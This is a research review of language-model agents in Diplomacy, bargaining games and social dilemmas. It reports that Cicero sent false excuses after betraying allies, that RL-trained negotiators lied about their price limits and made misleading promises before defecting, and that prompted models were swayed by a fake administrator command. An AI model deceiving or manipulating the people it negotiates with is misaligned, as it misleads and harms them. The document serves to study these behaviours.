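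In 180 games among copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Sending meaningful messages added at most 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games are weak evidence about negotiation with people, but they are consistent with the view that Cicero's strength came from its moves.

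*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned Cicero into an adviser and showed its suggestions to 41 players over twelve games. Beginners accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves but only 6.3 percent of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4 percent of the moves and 3.4 percent of the messages.

### Was Cicero honest?

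Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues say they controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partner". The design partly supports this, since Cicero wrote its messages to match the move it intended to make at that moment. The researchers had a practical reason for this design, because a player caught lying loses allies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments, a concept from work by Kramár and colleagues (2022) on agreements between Diplomacy agents. A player breaks a commitment by saying it will make a move and then ordering something else. This happened in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2 percent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of people's messages to one another. These differences are tentative, because only about half of the cases flagged by the detection program were real.

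People also admitted to lying more often to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (roughly 5 percent) and 45 of their messages to other people (roughly 2 percent). Yet they suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4 percent of its messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from people. These suspicions are poor evidence about Cicero, because players were bad at spotting lies. Only five of the 162 human messages they suspected were lies.

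Zijlstra's account, in Dharna and colleagues, is more damaging to Meta's claim. When Cicero planned to attack an ally, its language model produced honest messages about the plan, but the filter rejected all of them because they would have hurt Cicero's position, so the ally heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero quite often sent an apology that falsely claimed it had not seen the ally's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it learned this excuse from human games, where people often use it after a silence. Players often forgave Cicero and kept cooperating, at least the first time.

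This is one person's recollection, but it fits the published design, which included this kind of filter. It also fits the low rate of broken commitments, because comparing promised moves with actual orders would not reveal the silence or the false excuse. Cicero could also break a sincere promise, since it recomputed its plan after every message and played the latest one. "Largely honest" therefore fairly describes what Cicero said about its current plans, but not how it treated its allies.

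### Training a language model to choose the moves

In Cicero, separate networks chose the moves and the language model only wrote messages. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tuned a language model to choose the moves, in the version of Diplomacy where players don't talk. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, which makes far too many combinations to compare. DipLLM therefore chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen.

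The training data came from games played by DipNet, an older program that imitates people. For each position, piKL estimated the value of different combinations of orders, and the researchers split these values into one value $Q$ per unit. The language model's weights $\phi$ then moved to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(Q)\,\log \pi_\phi(a \mid s, \text{earlier orders})\big]$$

so the model imitated every recorded order $a$ in board position $s$, but imitated valuable ones more strongly. The target is a policy of the same kind as in piKL, which weighs value against human habit. Xu, Chai and colleagues prove that splitting the decision by unit leaves this target unchanged. Their proof that it leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games.

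When one copy of a program played against six copies of another, DipLLM scored 23.0 percent on average and Cicero 20.8 percent, with neither using its planner during play. DipLLM also won more than an equal share (one-seventh) of games against six copies of Cicero that did use a planner. DipLLM's developers say it needed 1.5 percent as much training data as Cicero, but Meta had not published Cicero's figure, so they estimated it from Cicero's use of graphics processors.

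Splitting the decision into steps mattered as much as fine-tuning. Against six copies of DipNet, the full method scored 29.4 percent. It scored 9.9 percent without fine-tuning, and 0.8 percent with fine-tuning but all orders chosen in one step.

DipLLM learned from games and values supplied by other programs, not from self-play. It also played only against programs, so it is unclear how it would do with human allies. Richelieu, which Guan, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, does play against itself and draws on that experience later, but its weights never change. Xu, Chai and colleagues built a prompted agent from Richelieu's techniques, and it did poorly in their tests, though it may not have matched the original.

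End-to-end training on the full game still faces largely the same obstacle that Cicero's developers met, which is the amount of dialogue it would have to generate. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and training would have to generate messages for all seven players over a very large number of games. It would also need a way to keep the messages in language that people understand. So far, researchers have trained models to negotiate mainly in much smaller bargaining games.

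### How often do prompted models break promises?

Language models can now play full games of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves, so even a model with 24 billion weights can finish a game. They counted broken promises for four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o found and classified the promises, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises each model broke.

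| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To support a unit | To attack together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 65.8% | 59.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 74.4% | 62.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 71.8% | 61.6% |

Overall, the rates ran from 35.2 percent for Gemini to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. They aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76 percent, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

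Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but mistakes in writing orders explain the two right-hand columns at least as well. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order, which untrained models often get wrong. The first column is better evidence of a difference in loyalty, because keeping a promise not to attack mostly requires restraint, and Kimi-K2 broke these promises at more than twice Gemini's rate. Even so, eight games per model is a small sample, and the judges were copies of one model.

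A model's instructions also affect how it plays. As Duffy and colleagues urged Mistral-Small more strongly to attack, the share of its units that stayed put fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent. Betrayal rates measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

Prompted models are also easy to manipulate. In a separate test, one player had to win over six copies of Mistral-Small that regarded it as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these tactics and changed the recipients' attitude more than twice as much.

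### Copying human negotiators

Human messages could provide a better starting point for training. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Each tactic was weakly correlated with gaining more supply centres that year (0.13 to 0.24), and discussing moves had the strongest correlation. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, since a player in a good position may have more to talk about.

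Three models then wrote replies at 1,000 points in these games, using a different mix of tactics from people. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought all three closer to the human mix, but they still offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. The fine-tuning trained them only to imitate single messages. The models never played a game, so nobody knows whether the new style would have won them allies or centres.

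### Changing the rules to reward peace

In ordinary Diplomacy, allies eventually have to turn on each other if one of them is to win. Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that Mukobi and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes that pressure. Each year a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its units, so a player with five centres and two units earns three. The game ends after a fixed number of years and has no single winner. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a disarmed player's centres are easy to capture, so the game is much closer to a social dilemma than the original.

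*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) uses Diplomacy to study translation errors, with seven copies of Gemma-4-31B that were prompted but not trained. In games lasting four in-game years, the copies did better when they could talk than when they had to stay silent or exchanged random messages, so the benefit came from the content of the messages. When some players used another language, a program translated the messages. Games in which it more often mistranslated "disarmament" as "armament" also had more failed orders and more clashes between units.

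All seven players were copies of one model, and none had been trained to maximise its own points. The results therefore don't show whether the peace would last if one player had learned to exploit its disarmed neighbours.

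## What do models learn when they are trained to bargain?

In bargaining, both sides gain from a deal, but every dollar off the price moves from the seller to the buyer. Language models trained to increase their own profit get better terms from other models, sometimes better than much larger models get. They also tend to mislead their partners, and some hold out for so much that worthwhile deals fail.

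In an early experiment, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of agents divided books, hats and balls that each agent valued differently. Both scored zero if they couldn't agree. The agents were small neural networks that first imitated 5,808 human negotiations and then practised against a copy. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from normal English, so the researchers froze one copy and continued some training on human dialogues. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the frozen copy's 4.2. With people it averaged only 4.3, slightly less than the imitation model's 4.7, because more people walked away without a deal. In some games, agents that also planned ahead showed interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it.

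### Learning from the best conversations

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this game with GPT-3.5 and no human examples. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, producing 1,000 records, one for each player in each game. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the records with above-average rewards, then repeated the process up to ten times.

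They also varied the goal. If a player's items are worth $X$ points to it and the partner's items are worth $Y$ to the partner, the player's reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y.$$

A deal worth 7 points to the player and 5 to the partner gives a reward of 12 in the cooperative version ($\lambda = 1$), 7 in the partly competitive original ($\lambda = 0$) and 2 in the zero-sum version ($\lambda = -1$). The table shows average scores before training and at their highest.

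| Goal | In self-play | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Partly competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 (14 times) | 0.8 → 4.9 (6 times) |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 (17 times) | 4.6 → 11.6 (2.5 times) |

The gains look large because GPT-3.5 performed badly before training. It reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8 percent of games, and it often failed because it referred to items that didn't exist or used the wrong values for them. After training, it reached a valid agreement in more than 90 percent of games. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 in self-play without this training.

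The model mostly learned to finish the game. Its score in partly competitive games where it reached a deal with a person did not rise with further training. Fine-tuning on 300 human games raised its average score with people from 0.7 to 4.8, and self-play after that raised it to at most 5.7.

Training also caused different problems under each goal. In the partly competitive version, conversations became shorter and less varied, and only 49 percent of games with people ended in a deal that neither player could improve without hurting the other. In the cooperative version, conversations grew so long that some people didn't read the messages in full. Scores with people began to fall before the tenth round. By then the model reached a deal in 91 percent of games with itself but in only 64 percent of games with people.

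In the zero-sum version, self-play failed altogether. A player that would get less than its partner does better by refusing, so few games ended in a deal the model could learn from. At the end of a game, each player privately submits a list of the items it will take, and the deal is valid if the two lists add up to the whole pool. The model learned to list the items its partner should take instead. Two copies that both make this mistake still reach a valid deal, but a copy playing with an ordinary partner does not. In early tests, about 95 percent of games with people ended without agreement. The model still wrote readable English, but it had learned a private convention much like the hints in Hanabi.

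### A buyer that beats larger models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a stronger model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, and a program stopped it from selling below cost. The buyer knew its budget $B$ but not the seller's cost $C$. For a deal at price $P$ it received the reward

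$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

For example, one buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. A deal at $30 earns the buyer a reward of 26/32.76, or about 0.79. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. When the budget is below the seller's cost, any deal earns a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away.

The buyer went through four phases. It started with offers close to its budget and, over the first 12 updates, learned to open much lower. From update 12 to 20, its offers were so low that many talks ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers and closed more deals. After update 30, its offers fell again, but about 90 percent of talks still succeeded because it kept the seller talking for longer.

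Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 new products and with new sellers. The table shows the share of the gap between budget and cost that each buyer captured in completed deals. GPT-5.4, run at high reasoning effort, was the best of the untrained buyers.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Told to beg | 0.70 | 0.42 |
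| Told to insult the buyer | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Told to refuse almost everything | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With the training seller, both buyers closed about 92 percent of deals. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer closed 75 percent, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91 percent. If failed talks count as zero, the trained buyer still averages about 0.31 and GPT-5.4 about 0.17.

The buyer therefore learned something that works against sellers other than its training partner. However, the three hostile sellers were the training seller with different instructions, so GPT-5.4 was the only new model it faced. The rival buyers also had no practice at this game. Liu and colleagues did not test the buyer with people. People walked away from Lewis and colleagues' agents, and they might also walk away from such low offers.

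Part of the buyer's new skill, which Liu and colleagues describe as persuasion, was lying. In the cologne example, the trained buyer told the seller that it could "go no higher" than $30, although its budget was $56. The reward depends only on the price, so a false limit that the seller believes earns as much reward as a good argument.

### Which training method works best?

*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) compared three ways of training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that played against a frozen copy of itself. The first two, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), split a conversation into several branches at one of the model's turns and play each branch to the end to see how different replies turn out. GRPO converts the outcomes into advantages, while DPO compares the replies in pairs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse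 one. The third method, STaR, trains the model to imitate only the most successful conversations, much as Liao and colleagues did.

| Training | Rock-paper-scissors, games won | Pricing, share of monopoly profit | Bargaining, share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

In the pricing game, two firms sell the same product, and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. If they cooperate perfectly, each earns 0.5. The DPO model made a misleading promise and defected, urging its rival to keep prices high and then undercutting it.

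Training rewarded the model for profit and added a large bonus for what Conchello Vendrell and colleagues call leverage, which is the most the model could earn given what its rival was about to do. This directly rewarded manipulation, because the model could increase its bonus by persuading the rival to charge more, which made undercutting the rival more profitable.

The ranking of the methods is tentative because it comes from one small model and has no error estimates. However, STaR's weak results fit Liao and colleagues' finding that imitating good games teaches a model little about bargaining.

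All these methods train on very little feedback, because each conversation gets a single score and the model will probably never write the same sentences again. *ARIA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups statements with similar meanings and gives each one its group's average reward. If three ways of offering to split the difference led to rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, each gets 0.4. This averages out some of the luck but also hides real differences between the statements. The method improved results by about 10 percent on average across four tasks, two of them negotiations.

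### What is a fair price for rice?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty as well as profit. In its game, a buyer and a seller each have a reservation price, which is the price they could get on the open market and so the worst they should accept. In each round, both send a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. If they reach no deal within the allowed rounds, usually six, neither gains anything.

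Suppose a bag of rice is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer. Any price $p$ in between benefits both. The Nash bargaining solution is the price that maximises the product of their gains:

$$(2 - p)(p - 1).$$

At $1.25 the product is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. At $1.50 it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest value, so the solution is to split the gain equally. John Nash showed that maximizing this product is the only rule with four properties: it treats players in the same position alike, wastes no gain, doesn't depend on the units used to measure the gains, and gives the same answer if an option that wasn't chosen is removed.

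The Nash bargaining solution differs from a Nash equilibrium. If both players insist on $1.10, neither can gain by changing only its own offer, so $1.10 is an equilibrium price. The same is true of $1.90. Self-play could settle on either price, which makes bargaining a problem of equilibrium selection.

The researchers drew new reservation prices for each game and varied which prices they gave each player. In the four conditions, they gave both prices to both players, both prices to only the seller, both prices to only the buyer, or each player only its own price. A player that wasn't given the other's price was given the range that price was drawn from.

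When models that had not been trained to bargain played each other, the less-informed player took most of the gain, although theory predicts that a better-informed player can do so. Between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer took 70 percent of the gain when only the seller knew both prices, and the seller took 68 percent when only the buyer knew them. Four other models showed the same pattern. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed player makes ambitious offers and the informed one concedes.

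GPT-5.2 acted as judge. It read each conversation, knew both reservation prices and rated the players' honesty on this scale:

| Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lies about its own limit |
| 1 | Makes misleading claims without technically lying |
| 2 | Keeps harmful information to itself but doesn't mislead |
| 3 | Is fairly open while pursuing its own interest |
| 4 | Helps the other side even against its own interest |

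When only one player knew both prices, that player averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five models. Misleading claims were therefore common before any training, though they didn't win the informed player a better price.

### Training for profit

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, to maximise its own share of the gain. They trained a buyer against a frozen seller, a seller against a frozen buyer, and finally one model in both roles. Each experiment used both GRPO and CISPO, a variant of GRPO that limits update size differently.

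The next table covers games in which only the trained player knew both reservation prices, as in training. The table gives price changes as fractions of the gap between those prices, so for the rice, a change of −0.45 means a price 45 cents lower.

| Trained player | Method | Change in price | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
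| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Training either player moved the price in that player's favour and made the player less honest by the judge's ratings. The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, to the equivalent of about $2.03 for the rice. The buyer's average share of the gain fell from 63 percent to −3 percent. A competent buyer would never accept a price above its limit, so part of the seller's success came from exploiting a weak partner. Hard bargaining also reduced the share of games that ended in a deal, by 13 percentage points with the GRPO seller and 28 with the CISPO seller.

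When one model learned both roles, the outcome usually favoured the seller, although two equally skilled copies might be expected to settle near the midpoint. When only the buyer knew both prices, the average price rose by 0.19 of the gap with GRPO and 0.22 with CISPO. It rose by 0.15 and 0.23 when neither player knew the other's price, but changed by at most 0.04 when only the seller knew both.

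The two copies also earned less in total than before training, because more talks failed. With CISPO, in games where only the buyer knew both prices, they realised 90 percent of the possible gain before training and 83 percent afterwards. The seller's share rose by 15 points while the buyer's fell by 22. The total fell most, by 14 points, when the jointly trained seller faced an untrained buyer.

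Miceli-Barone and colleagues call this outcome an equilibrium, but they did not test whether either player could gain by changing its strategy. It resembles a social dilemma, because each player gets a better price by holding out but both lose if the deal fails. It is unclear why the seller did better than the buyer.

The jointly trained model became less honest mainly when it played the seller. When neither player knew the other's price, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's score barely changed with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

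### Can a language model measure honesty?

A judge that has the true prices can detect a plain lie. In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and the judge gave it a score of 0.

Other ratings are harder to interpret. In a negotiation over salt, the seller's limit was $4.52 and the buyer's was $6.17. The untrained seller offered "a fair price", asked for $5.50 and scored 2 for honesty. After joint training, the seller opened with almost the same words but asked for $7.00, and scored 0. The judge may have reacted to a later message, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the offers changed while the language stayed bland. The honesty score may therefore partly measure how hard a player bargains. A high opening offer isn't a lie, since people who haggle don't usually take it as a statement of the seller's limit.

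While the buyer was training, the seller's honesty score also fell by about 0.1 in most comparisons, although the seller's weights were frozen. Either the tougher buyer provoked more misleading replies, or the judge's rating of one player affected its rating of the other. The seller's drop is too small to explain the buyer's drop of 0.35, so the link between training for profit and dishonesty is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

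Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't report comparing the judge with human raters. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of deception in a bidding game with those of human raters and found close agreement. A cleaner test for bargaining would hide the offers from the judge, or have a program compare each claimed limit with the true one.

Liao and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, but they don't show that the model lied less after self-play. In the partly competitive game, GPT-4 flagged problems in 27 percent of messages before self-play and 6 percent after it, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92 percent of a sample. These problems included impossible proposals and contradictions of earlier agreements as well as lies, so most of the improvement could come from fewer mistakes.

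### Would an honesty reward or a stronger tie help?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that dishonesty grew even though training penalized the model for moving away from its original behavior. But the penalty was very weak, with a weight of 0.001. As with the penalty for departing from human play in Diplomacy, a weight this small lets even a slight gain from lying outweigh the original model's tendencies.

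A stronger penalty for departing from the original model would therefore probably reduce deception, but it would also make legitimate bargaining skills harder to learn. At best, it would keep the model as honest as it was before training, and the untrained models already misled their partners. None of these experiments varied the penalty to measure this trade-off. GameTalk used a penalty weight of 0.1 and still produced a deceptive model, but its bonus for leverage encouraged manipulation.

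None of them tested an honesty reward either, although Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend trying such measures. Such a measure works only if the expected penalty for lying exceeds the expected profit. If a lie adds 0.1 to the reward and the judge catches 80 percent of lies, the penalty must be more than 0.125.

Ying and colleagues' experiments suggest that honesty can be a disadvantage in competition. Their agents competed for contracts and revised their own instructions after each session, while their weights stayed fixed. Deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks, whereas honest ones often stopped working.

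The penalty's effect also depends on what the judge examines. If it reads only the messages, a model can avoid the penalty by staying vague. A judge that also considers the offers may penalise hard bargaining that involves no lie. A program that checks explicit claims would not penalise honest hard bargaining, but a model could still evade it by being vague. In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, training on wins and losses reduced outright falsehoods outside the games but increased evasive answers. A reward that only penalised false claims could have the same effect on a negotiator.

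## Does reinforcement learning make cooperative models defect?

In bargaining games, it is hard to tell whether a negotiator got a better price by arguing well or by being greedy. Selfishness is easier to see in simpler social dilemmas. When researchers trained small language models on these games, each for its own reward and against another learner, the models ended up defecting even if they had cooperated at first. Small neural networks have avoided this by also training against many fixed strategies, but it is unclear whether that would work for language models.

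### Why selfish training favours defection

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, a player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $p$ whatever the player does. Cooperating then earns $3p$ per round on average, and defecting earns $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$. The gain from defecting is

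$$(1 + 4p) - 3p = 1 + p.$$

Defection therefore pays best against the kindest partners.

A partner that answers defection with defection changes the sum. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 30 points and constant defection earns 5 + 9 = 14. But most partners retaliate less reliably. Suppose the partner reacts only to the previous round and is more likely to cooperate after a cooperative move than after a defection, by a margin $d$. Defecting still gains $1 + p$ now, but it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating next round by $d$. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a player that cooperates in that round and 4 to one that defects. If the player will defect next round with probability $x$ in any case, cooperating now pays only when

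$$\gamma d\,(3 + x) > 1 + p.$$

With $p$ and $x$ at one half and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, $d$ must be above 0.48. A partner that cooperates 60 percent of the time after cooperation and 40 percent after defection has a $d$ of only 0.2.

Defection earns more from such a start, so self-play tends to make a player less likely to cooperate, even after its partner has cooperated. Because the partner is a copy, it also becomes less responsive to cooperation, and $d$ shrinks. Two tit-for-tat players would earn far more, but a player that starts rewarding cooperation benefits mainly after its partner has learned to cooperate in response, and independent training doesn't account for a player's effect on its partner's learning.

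A known final round adds another reason to defect, because nobody can retaliate after it. This probably doesn't explain the results below, since Piche and colleagues found no difference between games of fixed and random length.

### Three games with the same temptation

Besides the disguised prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues used two games about dividing items. Each game lasts ten rounds.

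In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. The whole pile is worth the same to both players, but they value at least one kind of item differently. Both state at the same time how many of each item they want. If they claim $a$ and $b$ of the ten hats, the first player receives

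$$10 \cdot \frac{a}{\max(10,\; a+b)}.$$

If both players claim all ten hats, each gets five. A larger claim never reduces a player's own share, so claiming everything is always a best response within a single round. But it can be very wasteful. Suppose each hat is worth 1 point to Alice and 10 to Bob, and Bob claims them all. If Alice also claims them all, she gains 5 points and Bob loses 50.

Trust-and-Split has only ten coins, but the players don't know what the coins are worth. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins under the same rule. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so players can discover lies and retaliate. Their combined score is highest if they tell the truth and leave all the coins to the player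 with the winning hand.

The rules imply the following average points per round, assuming honest messages in Trust-and-Split.

| Game | Both cooperate | Greedy player facing a cooperator | Cooperator facing a greedy player | Both greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 52.5 | 25 | 27.5 |

All three games are social dilemmas, but they differ in how much a player gains by defecting. In Trust-and-Split, a player who is greedy towards a cooperator gains only 2.5 points per round, while the partner loses 25.

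### Every model became greedy

Piche and colleagues used multi-agent GRPO, a form of independent training, to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by self-play on each game. In all three games, every model's average reward converged to the level of greedy play.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with a higher payoff, which gradually fell during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, whereas Llama and Gemma started with low scores and became greedy without first improving. Llama and Gemma therefore had little cooperation for training to destroy in those two games.

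In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which hand they had and then claimed all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner would claim everything anyway. When Piche and colleagues trained a model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which could be talked into claiming less, the trained model sometimes lied about which hand wins.

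More varied self-play didn't prevent the drift. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B played about half its matches against saved earlier versions of itself, yet all three runs in each game still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of the same model may be too alike for it to learn anything about reciprocity by playing against them.

The experiments don't show whether a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model would help. The settings that Piche and colleagues list include no such penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty weight of only 0.001 in the other two games.

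### Other algorithms, longer games and larger models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same drift with a different algorithm and games twice as long. They trained pairs of Gemma-2-2b models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a learned estimate of future reward as its baseline. Each game had 20 rounds, and the models saw the rules and the latest pair of moves. In all five runs, both players ended up earning 1.00 per round, the payoff of mutual defection. These models answered with a single token, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason in writing before they move.

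An earlier experiment is harder to explain. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) also trained Gemma-2-2b on a disguised prisoner's dilemma. With a selfish reward, it learned to defect against both another learner and a fixed tit-for-tat player, even though cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more in a long game. The training software may be part of the explanation. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to write their own version of PPO because the standard one in a widely used library treats each reply as a separate one-step problem. A model trained that way isn't rewarded for the cooperation its move brings about in the next round. This is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero in the inequality above, in which case defection always earns more.

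None of these experiments trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Tests of larger models without this training give mixed evidence about how cooperative they would be at the start of it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 10 of 12 combinations of frontier model and prompt. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, and that they cooperate less in repeated games when their partners keep changing.

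Large models may also retaliate more reliably. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated with one another, but pairing any of them with a defecting 8-billion-weight model led to mutual defection. A model that retaliates this reliably has a high $d$, so the sum above predicts that selfish training might reinforce its cooperation. Testing this prediction would require training such a model.

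There is even less evidence on larger groups, where cooperation should in theory be harder. In a public goods game, players contribute tokens to a pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each token returns only 0.4 to its contributor. A player that punishes one defector by no longer contributing also hurts the two who cooperated. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) notes that mixed-motive environments already exist for evaluating models and urges researchers to use them for training.

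### Selfish learners that did cooperate

The main counterexample is *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), in which Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The models chose each move based on the whole history of the game. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed players with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The learners were not told which kind of opponent they faced, and they maximised only their own rewards. Both training algorithms led to cooperation, even though one was ordinary independent training.

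Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, and tested each one separately with their second algorithm:

1. Facing many kinds of opponent, a learner has to work out during the game whom it is playing and adjust. Some fixed players reward cooperation and others don't.
2. A player that adjusts in this way is open to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to make cooperation the copy's best option while keeping the larger share for itself.
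3. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and from one update to the next.

Practice against varied strategies raises $d$ because each learner now responds strongly to what the other does. Two further tests fit this account. Learners fell into mutual defection when they trained only against each other, and also when they were told who their opponent was and so did not need to infer it from its moves. The first test does not fully isolate the effect of varied opponents, because it also removed some preparatory training on games between fixed players.

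Language models already adjust to what they read in a conversation, so Weis and colleagues expect the approach to work for them too. However, the models that Piche and colleagues trained also had this ability and still became greedy. If the explanation is right, this happened because they lacked suitably varied opponents, and playing against saved copies of themselves did not make up for that.

### Lessons in the prompt

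Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, reported "learned pessimism" in four models with roughly 70 billion weights or more. The models played a series of short social dilemmas before a ten-round public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. They earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for groups that went straight to it. The study compared groups that had played the earlier games with groups that hadn't, so it isn't evidence that training makes models defect.

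No weights changed in this experiment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which Madmoun and Lahlou put at the start of the players' next prompts. Defection is rational in very short dilemmas, so Claude warned that cooperation fails, and the players applied this warning to a longer game where cooperation could have worked. When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", average earnings rose to 251.1 tokens, and the share of pessimistic reasoning fell from 62 percent to under 5 percent. The reported cooperation rate is 0 percent with either kind of lesson, which is hard to reconcile with such different earnings. At most, the experiment shows that bad advice can discourage cooperation.

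### A failure of training, or obedience?

The models that became greedy were rewarded only for their own points, and each player's prompt in Split No-Comm includes the instruction "Maximize your total points over the whole game". A person who sends an agent to negotiate may want it to pursue only their interests. Some economists treat the generosity of untrained models as a defect. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes it as "excessive cooperation" and fine-tunes GPT-4o to act as either a self-interested or a moral player.

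On this view, the remedy is to change the reward. Tennant and colleagues got the same small model to cooperate by adding moral rewards. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training with such rewards on numerical games also reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35 percent, but only when the model trained on public goods games, not on two-player reciprocity games.

The case for calling it a failure rests on the same instruction. Two greedy players earn 10 points each over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, while two cooperators earn 30 each, so the models got worse by the measure in their own prompt. A selfish reward doesn't always produce this result. A Qwen model that Piche and colleagues trained to earn points for itself learned to cooperate when its partner was a frozen agent that punished greed.

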